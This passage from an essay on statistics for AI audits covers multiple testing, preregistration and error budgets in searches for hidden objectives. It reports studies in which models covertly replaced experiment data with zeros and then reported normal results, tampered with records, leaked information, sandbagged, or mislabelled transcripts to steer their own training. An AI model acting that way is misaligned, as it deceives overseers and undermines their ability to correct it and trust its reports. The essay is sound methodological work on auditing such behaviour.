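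The new method could also mislead. Baobab improved by 10 points on the science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. The team had no time to train Yew, or to train Oak on the security puzzles. Training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its performance on the puzzles, and the team lowered its credence that Oak was sandbagging to 49 per cent. The wider search found one sandbagging model but missed the other, and the team finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

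### Ten guesses and no clean model

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the AI investigator's success rate over ten guesses measures sensitivity, or how often it finds a behaviour that is there. The rate was meant for comparing tools, and it is reasonable for that purpose because the investigator gets ten guesses with each one. Each tool also gets 16 runs on every model, so a lucky run makes little difference.

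The success rate contains no information about false detections. Even in a successful run, most of the guesses are wrong. If the investigator always made ten different guesses and at most one was right, the best tool's success rate of 58 per cent would mean that about 6 per cent of its guesses were correct. (A guess that doesn't match isn't always false, because the models may have other odd behaviours that nobody planted.)

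Sheshadri and colleagues report no runs of the investigator on a clean model. They used the original, unmodified model as a baseline to confirm that the planted behaviours were stronger than normal, but they didn't ask the investigator to audit it. Such a test would be rather unfair with the existing instructions. The investigator is told in its prompt that the model has a planted behaviour, and in reminders to keep searching even if it is certain it has found one. It is also told to aim for close to the full number of guesses if the evidence allows. An investigator that follows these instructions will probably report a planted behaviour in every model it audits. In that case, it is equally likely to report one whether or not the model is clean, so the mere fact that it reports one has a likelihood ratio of 1.

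Some planted behaviours, such as flattery and agreeing with users who are wrong, are also well-known faults of chatbots, so an investigator could list them without sending the model a message. Running the investigator without access to the model would show how many of its successes come from guessing.

A benchmark provides some indirect evidence of false leads. One tool steered the models' activations towards honesty, and the steered models often produced false confessions of faults. The investigator followed these up and succeeded in only 22.3 per cent of runs, compared with 35.5 per cent using ordinary chat. A false confession wastes the investigator's time in the benchmark, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model might report it as the finding.

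### Rates from a search for failures

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate search for bad behaviour. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, invented situations in which an AI agent could do harm. They simulated these with Petri, an AI auditor that plays the other people involved, and read the transcripts. They revised the scenarios as they went and present the clearest failures as case studies.

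In one scenario, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment its team has approved. In that role, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros, then reported that everything had gone normally. The published transcript supports the claim that the model did this once in a simulation, no matter how many other scenarios were tried first.

To estimate how often models interfere covertly, the team ran the finished scenario 20 times on each of twelve models and had another AI model classify the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered covertly in 11 of its 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The AI judge found no covert interference in the other ten models' 200 runs, which suggests that it rarely reports covert sabotage where there is none.

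Twenty runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model misbehaves in 11 of 20 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate of misbehaviour is about 34 to 74 per cent. If it misbehaves in none, the interval still reaches 16 per cent. These intervals cover only chance variation between runs of one scenario. More runs can correct for a lucky streak, but they can't show how typical the scenario is. Suppose researchers try 200 scenarios, and a model misbehaves half the time in one of them and never in the others. New runs of that scenario will confirm the 50 per cent rate, but the rate across all 200 scenarios is 0.25 per cent, and the rate in real use could be higher or lower than either figure.

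Lynch and colleagues call their frequencies a rough ballpark and advise caution, because they were looking for interesting failures and often tailored the details to the models they were testing at the time. They developed the sabotage scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model with a low rate might fail just as badly in a scenario developed for it. They therefore say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but can't rank the models.

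This bias would be hard to correct for because its size and direction aren't predictable. The team developed a scenario about covering up fraud largely on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 then tampered with records in only 2 of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4, which wasn't a main target, did so in all 20. In a scenario about leaking confidential information, Opus 4.5 had leaked more in earlier versions with a more active human go-between, but it leaked nothing in 20 runs of the final version. Opus 4.5 therefore has no single leak rate, and an auditor who could choose the version would have a good deal of control over the measured rate.

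### Does the behaviour come from a hidden objective?

Claims about motives need different evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticise research on whether AIs scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. They compare this research with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in the animals. They also complain that studies of scheming often lack control conditions.

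The auditor thinks the model that deleted a payment record was hiding evidence. A control would give the model the same files with an innocent payment in place of the suspicious one. If the model deletes that record just as often, it is probably tidying up badly. The auditor couldn't learn this from a thousand more transcripts of the original scenario.

One defence of these searches is that researchers sometimes claim only that a failure is possible, which needs no control condition. Looking hard for rare failures also makes sense when a model will have many opportunities to fail. If an agent does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, it will do so about 100 times in ten million. These are good reasons to search, but they don't support conclusions about motives. Words like "sabotage" and "scheming" imply a motive, so researchers who use them are usually claiming more than that a failure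 is possible.

Another possible explanation for the sabotage results is that Gemini 3.1 Pro was acting out what it took to be a story. It said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It interfered covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The difference and the sample are both small, and a model can suspect a test without saying so. Lynch and colleagues conclude that they can't rule out a connection between suspecting a test and interfering.

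Another reply is to run the controls, as the researchers did in one experiment in the same study. While reading transcripts, they had noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes gave wrong labels when it judged other models' behaviour. They suspected that what would happen to the labels was influencing its answers, so they tested this. They collected 18 transcripts in which a model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked AI judges whether the model had complied. The correct answer was always no.

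The researchers then changed what the judge was told about the use of its labels:

- In the standard version, developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to train future models not to behave that way.
- In the reversed version, they would do this with transcripts labelled compliant.
- In a third version, the prompt didn't mention any such consequence.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of 90 calls in the standard version, 16.7 per cent in the reversed version and 27.8 per cent in the third. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4 per cent in the standard version to 3.3 per cent in the reversed one. The transcripts and correct answers were the same throughout, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the errors. This conclusion doesn't depend on how many transcripts the researchers read before they had the idea.

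The researchers' choices still affected the size of the effect. Opus 4.8's error rate was 50 per cent at first, because some of its answers reached the length limit before it gave a label. When the researchers raised the limit, the rate rose to 74.4 per cent, and they report both figures. The original wording also left room to count an ethical refusal as compliance. When they defined compliance more strictly, Mythos Preview's error rate in the standard version fell from 85.6 to 6.7 per cent, mostly because it stopped giving a usable label.

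The experiment is weaker evidence about differences between companies' models. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1 per cent of calls in the standard version and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1 per cent, both far below the Claude models' rates. But the researchers had chosen transcripts about the welfare of AI systems and mass surveillance, subjects on which Claude models often take a moral stand. They didn't search equally hard for subjects that might influence the other models.

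The experiment shows that the consequences of a label influenced which label the Claude judges gave in this kind of task, but it does not establish that they have a lasting hidden objective. A lasting objective should also show up in other tasks. The researchers tried one in which AI auditors conducted a whole simulated audit before labelling the result. Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs when the correct one would lead to training against refusals, and in none when the consequence was reversed. GPT-5.4 made no errors in either version.

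## Should a detection count for less because the search was unplanned?

Suppose two auditors have identical data on one feature of a model, and the feature passes a 5 per cent threshold. The first auditor planned to test only that feature. The second tested it after testing seven others and finding nothing. It isn't obvious that the second auditor has weaker evidence. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, trace disagreement over this kind of question back to the nineteenth century. John Stuart Mill thought that how a researcher arrived at a hypothesis made no difference to its support, and William Whewell disagreed.

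### One set of data, two verdicts

*Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) describes a study that compared a cancer drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for the Karnofsky index, a general measure of how well patients function. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests raises it to 0.07, so none of the ten differences is significant. If the researchers had named the index beforehand as their main interest, they would have needed no correction, even if they had picked it for no good reason.

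Suppose a second research group, which studies only the Karnofsky index, asks the first group for that part of the data. It runs one test and gets a significant result, which seems to need no correction. But if the first group had contacted the second, the correction would seem necessary again, because the first group could have contacted whichever group studied the most significant characteristic. The strength of the evidence would then depend on which group contacted the other.

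Pawitan and Sjölander think the problem comes from using p-values for two purposes. A p-value measures how far one set of data lies from what the null hypothesis predicts, regardless of what anyone planned. Researchers also use it as an error rate over imagined repetitions of the study, which depends on what they would have done each time.

### Would the search have exposed a mistake?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo sides with Whewell. On her account, a result supports a claim only if the method would probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. She calls this severity. The first auditor's method does fairly well by this standard, because 95 per cent of clean models would produce no hit, compared with only 66 per cent under the second auditor's eight tests.

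Mayo and Cox apply the idea to a researcher who runs 20 independent tests and reports only the smallest p-value, about 0.05. The chance of a false positive is about 64 per cent, as in the earlier calculation for twenty families. They object mainly because the method is bad at telling a real effect from a chance one in the case at hand, and less because such a researcher will often be wrong over a career.

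Some searches do no such harm. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, gives three examples:

- Police search a database for someone whose DNA matches a sample from a crime scene.
- Mayo once looked for a car whose tail fin fitted a dent in her 1976 Camaro, to find out what kind of car had hit it.
- Astronomers photographed the 1919 solar eclipse to test Einstein's prediction about the bending of light, and one set of images came out blurred. They used the same data to find the cause of the blurring and to test that explanation.

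In each case, the researcher chose the hypothesis because it fitted the data, but a wrong hypothesis would have been very unlikely to fit so well. The DNA search also differs from searching through 20 tests because somebody certainly left the sample. Each person who doesn't match is almost certainly innocent, so each one ruled out strengthens the case against the person who matches.

But the false-match rate has to be low enough for the whole search. The FBI's database has about 14 million profiles of convicted felons. If each innocent person's profile has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, and the culprit isn't in the database, the search has a 1.4 per cent chance of producing a false match. The second auditor's eight tests have a 34 per cent chance of producing a false detection.

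An AI investigator in *AuditBench* is in a position somewhat like that of the police, because every model has a planted behaviour and each behaviour the investigator rules out makes the others more likely. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. And if a test misses 40 per cent of real cases, a negative result is only weak evidence that a behaviour is absent.

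Critics object that severity depends on intentions. Pawitan and Sjölander imagine a scientist who collects 100 observations and gets a result of 2.1 standard deviations (p = 0.036), then mentions that they intended to collect 100 more if the first test had failed. To keep the overall error rate at 5 per cent, the threshold has to rise from 1.96 standard deviations to 2.18. The result is then no longer significant, even though the scientist never ran the second test. Mayo accepts this kind of consequence, because a test that allows two chances of success is easier to pass.

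### The likelihood and Bayesian reply

Those who follow the likelihood principle hold that data bear on a hypothesis only through the likelihood ratio. The ratio depends on the data the researcher observed, so plans and hypothetical results don't affect it. On this view, the data on the eighth feature support the claim about that feature equally for both auditors.

DNA searches show how far apart the answers can be. Pawitan (2021), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, compares three ways to measure the evidence when police have no suspect and find a single match in a database. With 14 million profiles and a false-match probability of one in a billion, they give the following likelihood ratios:

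| Approach | What the search does to the ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | Divides it by the size of the database | About 71 |
| Pure likelihood | Nothing | 1 billion |
| Bayesian | Raises it, because the search ruled out everyone else in the database | 2 billion |

The Bayesian figure assumes a 50 per cent chance, before the search, that the source of the sample was in the database. An expert committee of the US National Research Council recommended the frequentist method in 1996. Pawitan prefers the pure likelihood ratio because it measures what the data alone contribute.

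The figures differ so much because they apply to different hypotheses. The ratio of 71 is for the hypothesis that someone in the database is the source, which had odds of 1 to 1 before the search. The ratio of 2 billion is for the hypothesis that this particular person is the source, which had odds of about 1 to 28 million if everyone in the database was equally likely to be the source. Multiplying each ratio by its starting odds gives 71 to 1 in both cases. The pure likelihood ratio compares this person with a source outside the database, where the starting odds were 1 to 14 million, and multiplying again gives 71 to 1.

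The two sides can likewise agree about an audit if the auditor reports every result. Suppose 10 per cent of models have a hidden objective, which shows in exactly one of eight features, each equally likely. A test of the right feature is positive 60 per cent of the time, and a test of any other feature is positive 5 per cent of the time. The second auditor reports seven negative results and one positive.

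1. Someone concerned with error rates asks how often the whole search produces exactly one hit. This happens with 28 per cent of clean models (8 × 0.05 × 0.95^7) and 52 per cent of models with the objective. The ratio is 1.87, which raises the probability of a hidden objective from 10 to 17 per cent.
2. A Bayesian considers one feature at a time. If the objective is in the feature that passed, the eight results are 12 times as likely as they would be for a clean model (0.60/0.05). If it is in one of the other seven, they are 0.42 times as likely (0.40/0.95). The average over the eight features is (12 + 7 × 0.42)/8, which is again 1.87.

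Both calculations account for the size of the search. The first counts every way to get one hit, and the second spreads the prior probability over eight places.

After the second auditor's search, there is a 14 per cent chance that the objective is in the feature that passed. If the first auditor chose that feature at random, its prior probability was 1.25 per cent and the hit raises it to 13 per cent, almost the same as for the second auditor. But if the first auditor had good grounds to think that any hidden objective would be in that feature, the prior was 10 per cent and the hit raises it to 57 per cent. The first auditor's advantage therefore comes from having a reason to choose the feature, since choosing it in advance without one makes almost no difference.

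The agreement breaks down when the auditor withholds results. If the second auditor reports only the hit, and readers assume the auditor had good reason to test that feature, they will give the claim a 57 per cent probability when they should give it 14 per cent.

In *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019) defend the Bayesian approach and argue that selection is irrelevant once all the data are in view. But they also say that researchers should normally show all their p-values, because each result affects how readers should interpret related ones.

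Sjölander and Vansteelandt's main example is a Swedish study of whether changes in grandparents' food supply affected their grandchildren's risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. The researchers made eight comparisons, one for each combination of grandparent type and grandchild's sex. Only the one for paternal grandmothers and granddaughters was significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers made it the title of their paper. Sjölander and Vansteelandt ask how likely it is that such an effect exists in only one of the eight groups. The less likely this is, the more the seven nonsignificant results weaken the evidence for the significant one.

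How much less a detection should count depends on whether the failed searches would also have been likely to find the hidden objective. If the objective would normally leave traces in several neighbouring layers, a hit in one layer and nothing in the next is suspicious. The earlier calculation then overstates the evidence, because it assumed that the objective would show in only one place. But failures on unrelated themes hardly count against a hit, because finding no flattery, for example, is only weak evidence about whether a model sabotages experiments.

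Bayesian answers are reliable on average only if the prior matches the real distribution of effects, as Gelman points out in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016). Suppose an auditor gives each of 1,000 features a 10 per cent chance of being relevant, and the model is clean. About 50 features will pass by chance, and the auditor will then give each of them a 57 per cent chance of being relevant. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, that figure would be about 1 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 12 in both cases, so reporting it doesn't guard against a careless prior.

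### Are corrections needed at all?

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) that researchers shouldn't routinely correct for the number of tests. A correction reduces false positives but makes researchers miss more real effects. It also starts from a "universal null hypothesis", that chance explains everything in the data. Rothman thought this conflicts with the premise of empirical science, that nature follows regular laws. He argued that scientists should follow up leads that may turn out to be wrong, because otherwise they will miss important findings. Savitz and Olshan similarly complained in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data* (1995) that people often doubt a finding because of its context rather than the methods that produced it.

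Rothman's advice about leads applies well to audits, but the objection to the universal null hypothesis doesn't. In a search for one hidden behaviour, the hypothesis that there is nothing to find just means that the model is clean. Many models may be clean, so an auditor has to take this hypothesis seriously.

In *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, Rubin (2024) argues that the right error rate depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher tests whether men and women differ in their attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, and only biology gives a significant result (p = 0.011). The claim that they differ about biology depends on one test, with a 5 per cent error rate. Any of the three tests could support the claim that they differ about at least one science, so its error rate is 14 per cent without a correction. Rubin thinks researchers often correct for three tests and then make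 only the claim about biology, which needlessly reduces their statistical power.

By this reasoning, the second auditor could report without a correction that the eighth feature differs between the audited model and an ordinary one. But auditors rarely report only that. If the auditor concludes that the model has a hidden objective, and would have concluded the same from any of the eight features, the claim had eight chances to succeed and Rubin's own rule requires a correction.

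Goeman (2022), in a review of Rubin's earlier paper *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing*, rejects the rule itself. Goeman says the familywise error rate is the chance that a study makes any false claim, whether all or only some of its null hypotheses are true. In the cartoon Goeman uses as an example, scientists find no link between jelly beans and acne, then test 20 colours separately. The chance of at least one false claim is 64 per cent if no colour causes acne, and still 60 per cent if two colours do.

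Goeman also finds Rubin's rule illogical, because it lets the scientists claim that teal jelly beans cause acne but not that at least one colour does, although the second claim follows from the first. The cartoon scientists test individual colours only after their overall test has failed, then single out the one that passed. Goeman compares this to an unplanned subgroup analysis, and unplanned widening follows the same sequence.

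The positions are closer than they seem when researchers report every result. Goeman would consider uncorrected tests defensible if the scientists presented all 20 results side by side with equal emphasis. Mayo and Cox likewise say that each p-value in an experiment with several questions is correct for its own question, and that problems begin when researchers keep only the few questions with the smallest p-values.

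### What if the plan allows changes?

Preregistration should let readers compare the tests an auditor ran with the tests in the plan. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, accepts that this works for a fixed plan. If a researcher registers three tests and reports only the one that succeeded, a reader can see that the error rate was 14 per cent, not 5, so the minimum severity was 0.86, not 0.95.

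Rubin argues that the benefit disappears if researchers may depart from the preregistered plan. Suppose the plan specifies a test that assumes two groups have equal variance. In this sample they don't, so the researcher sensibly switches to a test without that assumption. Other samples would have led to other changes. Nobody can list every possible change, so the number of tests is unknown, and the familywise error rate, which depends on that number, can't be calculated. This extends Gelman and Loken's argument to preregistered research. Rubin adds that departures are normal, since about three-quarters of preregistered studies across five fields had at least one.

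Mayo and Cox would allow some changes without a correction. A researcher may switch to a logarithmic scale to make a relationship closer to a straight line, but not to get a smaller p-value. They compare choosing the more significant version to judging a marksman by a target drawn after the shots. Rubin asks what happens when the new scale both straightens the relationship and lowers the p-value. A reader would then need to know the researcher's motive, which no document can prove.

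That criticism is fair, but an unknown error rate isn't necessarily high. Two versions of a test on the same data usually agree, so switching between them adds little to the chance of a false detection. Searching seven more layers can raise that chance by as much as 35 percentage points. Readers need the original plan to see which kind of change the auditor made. Rubin's argument is stronger against plans with a vague clause like "investigate further if needed".

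Rubin also argues that preregistration is irrelevant to severity as Karl Popper understood it. Popper asked how much more probable the evidence is with the hypothesis than without it, and relied on other scientists to criticise the hypothesis and propose rivals. How a researcher chose the hypothesis didn't matter to him. But a critic who doesn't know about seven failed searches can't suggest luck as a serious rival explanation.

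Mayo's 2026 article gives two justifications for preregistration. The logical one is that selecting favourable results from a search changes the test's error rate, and so its severity. The social one is that preregistration lets other people check whether such selection has happened. Mayo sees a tension in calling for preregistration while measuring evidence with likelihood ratios or Bayes factors (a Bayesian form of likelihood ratio), which ignore error rates. She quotes the statistician Richard Royall, who accepted that the probability of misleading evidence matters in planning a study, but not in interpreting its results.

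Even on Mayo's view, the second auditor's evidence is weaker because of the number of tests, not the lack of a plan. An auditor who had planned all eight from the start, with the same 5 per cent threshold for each, would have run the same 34 per cent risk. A plan would have made it easier to divide the risk among the tests, and would have shown readers that there were eight.

### When is it worth searching further?

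An auditor may still have good reason to keep searching after a null result. The first search may have had little statistical power, and Mayo and Cox recall that Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of modern hypothesis testing, called it dangerous to treat such a null result as confirmation of the null hypothesis. Missing a hidden behaviour may also be much worse than raising a false alarm.

Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argue that disputes about corrections are mostly about how much harm each kind of error does. They think the Bonferroni correction suits only special cases, in which real effects are very rare and false positives do so much more harm than misses that researchers can accept power of only a few per cent for each hypothesis. But they also reject Rothman's advice to do without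 formal corrections, which they say is likely to be very misleading in a broad exploratory search because people can't keep track of so many weak results by intuition.

The earlier example with 1,000 audits can show how costs affect the decision. The planned family found nothing in 895 models, of which 40 had the behaviour. Searching seven more families flagged 20 of those 40 models and 258 clean ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that:

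- the extra search costs 2 days of work per model
- a follow-up investigation costs 10 days and always finds the truth
- withdrawing a clean model costs the equivalent of 300 days
- releasing a model with the behaviour costs the equivalent of 1,000 days

| After the null result, the auditors | Extra search | Handling hits | Missed behaviours | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
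| Search further and investigate every hit | 1,790 | 2,780 | 20,000 | 24,570 |
| Search further and treat every hit as proof | 1,790 | 77,400 | 20,000 | 99,190 |

On these figures, the auditors should search further, even though only 7 per cent of the new hits will be correct. The extra search is worthwhile as long as a missed behaviour loses more than about 230 days. But treating every hit as proof is much worse than not searching, because it leads to the withdrawal of 258 clean models. In practice, follow-up investigations also produce errors, which would reduce the benefit of searching.

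Greenland and Hofman distinguish the question of what evidence a study provides from the question of what to do about it. The table addresses only the second. If missing a behaviour meant losing 100,000 days instead of 1,000, the case for searching would be overwhelming, but still only 7 per cent of hits would be correct.

Auditors should report the strength of the evidence separately from their judgement about whether to act on it, because mistakes may affect other people differently. A developer loses money when an auditor wrongly accuses its model, while the public may bear most of the harm from a behaviour that the auditor missed. If the auditor reports a weak hit as a detection because a miss would be terrible, neither the developer nor the public can tell how strong the evidence was.

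Weak evidence can still justify drastic action. Suppose follow-up is impossible and missing a behaviour would lose 10,000 days. The expected loss is about 720 days if a flagged model is released and about 280 if it is withdrawn. The auditors should recommend withdrawing the model and also report that it is probably clean.

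## How can a plan made beforehand allow the search to widen?

Auditors who expect to keep looking after a null result can plan for a wider search before they start. If the plan names the families they may add and limits the total chance of a false detection, they can search all eight layers and keep that chance at 5 per cent instead of 34. This requires a stricter threshold in at least some of the layers.

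### What the plan has to fix

Vaccaro's preregistration template, in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, calls for enough detail that someone else could repeat the experiment. Researchers name the exact model version ("gpt-4-0125-preview", not just GPT-4). If they use the model over the internet, they also give the date, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. They include every prompt word for word. If another AI model scores the answers, they fix its version and instructions and say what happens when it refuses to score an answer. They also choose the main outcome, the statistical test, the threshold, and the rules for discarding unusable answers.

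The template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried while developing the experiment. Researchers who tried fifteen wordings before registering one may have done nothing wrong, but readers should know, since the researchers may have chosen that wording because it gave the expected result.

Researchers can register later stages as long as they also register the rule that leads to them. One of Vaccaro's examples is to add 500 tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20 per cent. An auditor can write a rule for escalation in the same form. For the eight-layer audit, the plan might contain these entries:

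| What to fix | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The checkpoint with a stated checksum |
| First family | All features of one named autoencoder at layer 20 |
| Prompts | 500 listed conversations for each layer |
| Threshold | A 4 per cent chance that any feature at layer 20 passes by luck |
| Judge | A named model version, with fixed instructions, decides whether a feature concerns deception |
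| Trigger for widening | No feature at layer 20 passes |
| Order of widening | Layers 24, 16, 28, 12, 32, 8 and 36 |
| Budget for the added layers | 1 per cent in total, in equal shares |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first detection or after layer 36 |

It also helps to decide in advance what each result will mean. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes an audit of tool-using language models in which the researchers sealed off their evaluation data while developing the method. Before opening the data, they fixed the main statistic, ten conditions that all had to hold, the order of the secondary tests, thirteen circumstances that would void the run, and the claim that each possible outcome would allow. They also ruled out turning a secondary test into the main result, which an auditor in effect does by reporting only the late hit.

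A proposal by Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, demands more than a detailed plan. It covers claims about how networks work internally and has three stages:

1. **Predict.** The researcher derives a prediction that could turn out false, registers the test for it before generating any test data, and runs the test blind on models held back for the purpose.
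2. **Intervene.** The researcher changes the supposed mechanism, with controls, and checks whether larger changes have larger effects.
3. **Validate.** The researcher tests the claim under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks. The registered thresholds eliminated 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses. On 300 new networks, 97.8 per cent of the blind test's positive predictions were right, and the test found 92 per cent of the true cases. Readers know that the two surviving hypotheses came from 15, so they can allow for the size of the search. An auditor with one suspect model doesn't have 300 others to test a prediction on, but can still register the prediction and freeze the settings before trying new kinds of prompt.

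### Dividing the error budget

Suppose the auditor will accept a 5 per cent chance of at least one false detection across the eight families, and each family's threshold already allows for the number of features in it. The auditor can divide the 5 per cent among the families in several ways.

**Equal shares** give each family 0.625 per cent, which is the Bonferroni correction again. The family that the auditor most suspects gets no larger a share than each of the other seven.

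**Fixed-sequence testing** gives the first family the full 5 per cent. If that family produces a detection, the auditor tests the second at 5 per cent too, and continues until a family produces none. No further correction is needed, because to make any false detection the auditor must first make one in the earliest family where there is nothing to find, and the chance of that is 5 per cent. But the method allows widening only after a detection. After a null result, the auditor can still explore the remaining layers but can't claim a confirmed detection in any of them.

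The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), its guidance for drug trials that measure several outcomes, includes this method. The 2017 draft gives an example in which the first outcome has a p-value of 0.250 and the second 0.0001. Researchers can't claim an effect on the second outcome, despite its low p-value. The draft calls such a claim a "post hoc rescue", because it would give the trial a second chance that its plan didn't allow.

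**The fallback method** reserves part of the significance level for later tests. In the draft's example, a heart trial tests exercise capacity at 4 per cent and reserves 1 per cent for mortality. If exercise capacity improves significantly, its 4 per cent passes to mortality, which the trial then tests at 5 per cent. Otherwise, the trial tests mortality at only 1 per cent. An auditor could likewise test the first layer at 4 per cent and divide the other 1 per cent among the remaining seven, about 0.14 per cent each.

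**Alpha-investing**, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed in 2008, treats the error budget as a bank balance. The auditor might start with 4.75 per cent and risk half the balance on each test. The first family gets a threshold of about 2.3 per cent. If it produces no discovery, the balance halves and the next family gets about 1.2 per cent. A discovery adds up to 5 percentage points to the balance, so a successful search can go on indefinitely. The auditor doesn't need to know in advance how many families there will be, but must set each threshold before seeing that family's result.

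Because of the refill, alpha-investing limits a version of the false discovery rate over a long search, not the chance of any false detection. This makes little difference to an auditor who has found nothing yet. If the model is clean, the chance that the search ever produces a detection is at most 4.75 per cent, because the auditor can spend only the opening balance until the first detection.

The table compares the plans, assuming that the behaviour shows in only one family and that a test at a 5 per cent threshold would find it 80 per cent of the time. In the last column, the first family has a 50 per cent chance of being the one with the behaviour, and the other seven share the remaining 50 per cent equally.

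| Plan | Threshold, first family | Threshold, later families after nulls | Chance of finding it if it is in the first | Average chance if it is in a later one | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.625% | 0.625% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed sequence | 5% | None | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Fallback, 4% and 1% | 4% | 0.14% | 77% | 31% | 54% |
| Fallback, 2.5% and 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.36% | 70% | 42% | 56% |
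| Alpha-investing, half the balance each time | 2.3% | 1.2%, falling to 0.02% | 69% | 34% | 51% |

Moving 1 per cent from the first family to a reserve for the other seven lowers the chance of finding a behaviour in the first only from 80 to 77 per cent, and makes it possible to confirm one elsewhere. Even an auditor who is 90 per cent sure of the first family has the same overall chance of success, 72 per cent, with the 4 and 1 split as with all 5 per cent in the first family.

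Stricter thresholds also matter less when more data are easy to collect. Sending about 2.4 times as many prompts would bring the chance of detection in a later family back to 80 per cent, even at a threshold of 0.14 per cent. An auditor can often send more prompts, whereas a drug trial could rarely recruit that many more patients.

### Deciding as the results come in

A method based on e-values lets the auditor choose the next family during the search. An e-value measures evidence as the winnings from a bet against the null hypothesis. The auditor starts with a capital of 1 and bets at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. In that case the capital doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore claim a detection at the 5 per cent level whenever the capital reaches 20.

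Suppose an auditor suspects that a model praises a company in 25 per cent of its answers about phones, when ordinary models do so in 10 per cent. Each answer that praises the company multiplies the capital by 0.25/0.10, or 2.5, and each other answer multiplies it by 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83. If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is exactly 1.

If five of the twenty answers praise the company, the capital is 6.3. That isn't enough, although the same result would have passed the ordinary test with a p-value of 4.3 per cent. But the auditor is allowed to send twenty more prompts because the first batch looked promising. If five of those answers also praise the company, the capital reaches 40. An ordinary p-value calculated from all forty answers would have to account for the decision to continue.

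This optional continuation also works after a disappointing result. Suppose only two of the first twenty answers praise the company, so the capital falls to 0.23, and the auditor decides to ask about cars instead. The plan needn't have mentioned cars, but the auditor has to collect new answers, fix the bet before seeing them, and carry over the 0.23. Eight praising answers out of twenty would multiply the capital by 171 and bring it to 40. Seven would multiply it by 57 and bring it to 13, which is too low for a detection. A detection would show that the model departs from the ordinary rate on at least one of the two subjects, but wouldn't prove which.

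An auditor who instead opened a fresh account for cars, with a capital of 1, could report the 57 and leave out the loss on phones. Picking the best of several e-values in this way isn't allowed. Suppose that in each of eight independent families, a clean model produces an e-value of 20 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise. Each e-value averages 1, as it should. The best of the eight is 20 in 34 per cent of searches, so it averages 6.7 and is no longer the result of a fair bet.

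The auditor may average all eight e-values, because the average still has an expected value of 1 for a clean model. This is the same as dividing the original capital equally among the families. If one family has an e-value of 20 and the other seven have 0, the average is only 2.5. With the other seven at 0, one family needs an e-value of 160 to bring the average to 20. It therefore needs eight times as much evidence as it would if tested alone, much as it would with an equal share of an error budget.

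Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies these ideas to experiments that change a model's activations and measure the effect on its behaviour. Researchers often watch the results as they arrive and then go looking for failures. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval doesn't allow for this, so Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which have a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value at every stage of the experiment at once. Confidence sequences are wider. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest fixed-size method gives a margin of 5 percentage points after 738 tests, while the simplest method that allows constant checking gives about 11. In Asiaee's experiments, a method based on betting cut the number of tests needed to reach a conclusion by a factor of 10 to 30.

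Asiaee also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. They draw some tests from the original distribution and some from the suspicious cases, then give the over-sampled cases less weight so that the average still describes the original distribution. They must choose how to sample each test before seeing its score. Asiaee treats choosing among many candidate components as a problem that needs a separate correction, because a method that allows continuous monitoring of one experiment doesn't account for reporting the best result out of fifty.

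### A registered test that failed

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) examines whether a language model that chooses one of two paths also has information in its activations about the path it rejects. It shows how a researcher can stick to a plan after a null result and still continue investigating.

The model, Gemma-4-31B-it, read descriptions of small mazes with rewards at the ends of their paths and answered A or B. Sion recorded its activations just before each answer. A probe then predicted which of six candidate places came second on the rejected path. The mazes came in pairs that differed in the rejected path, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right about both mazes. Guessing would get about 1 pair in 36 right, or 0.028.

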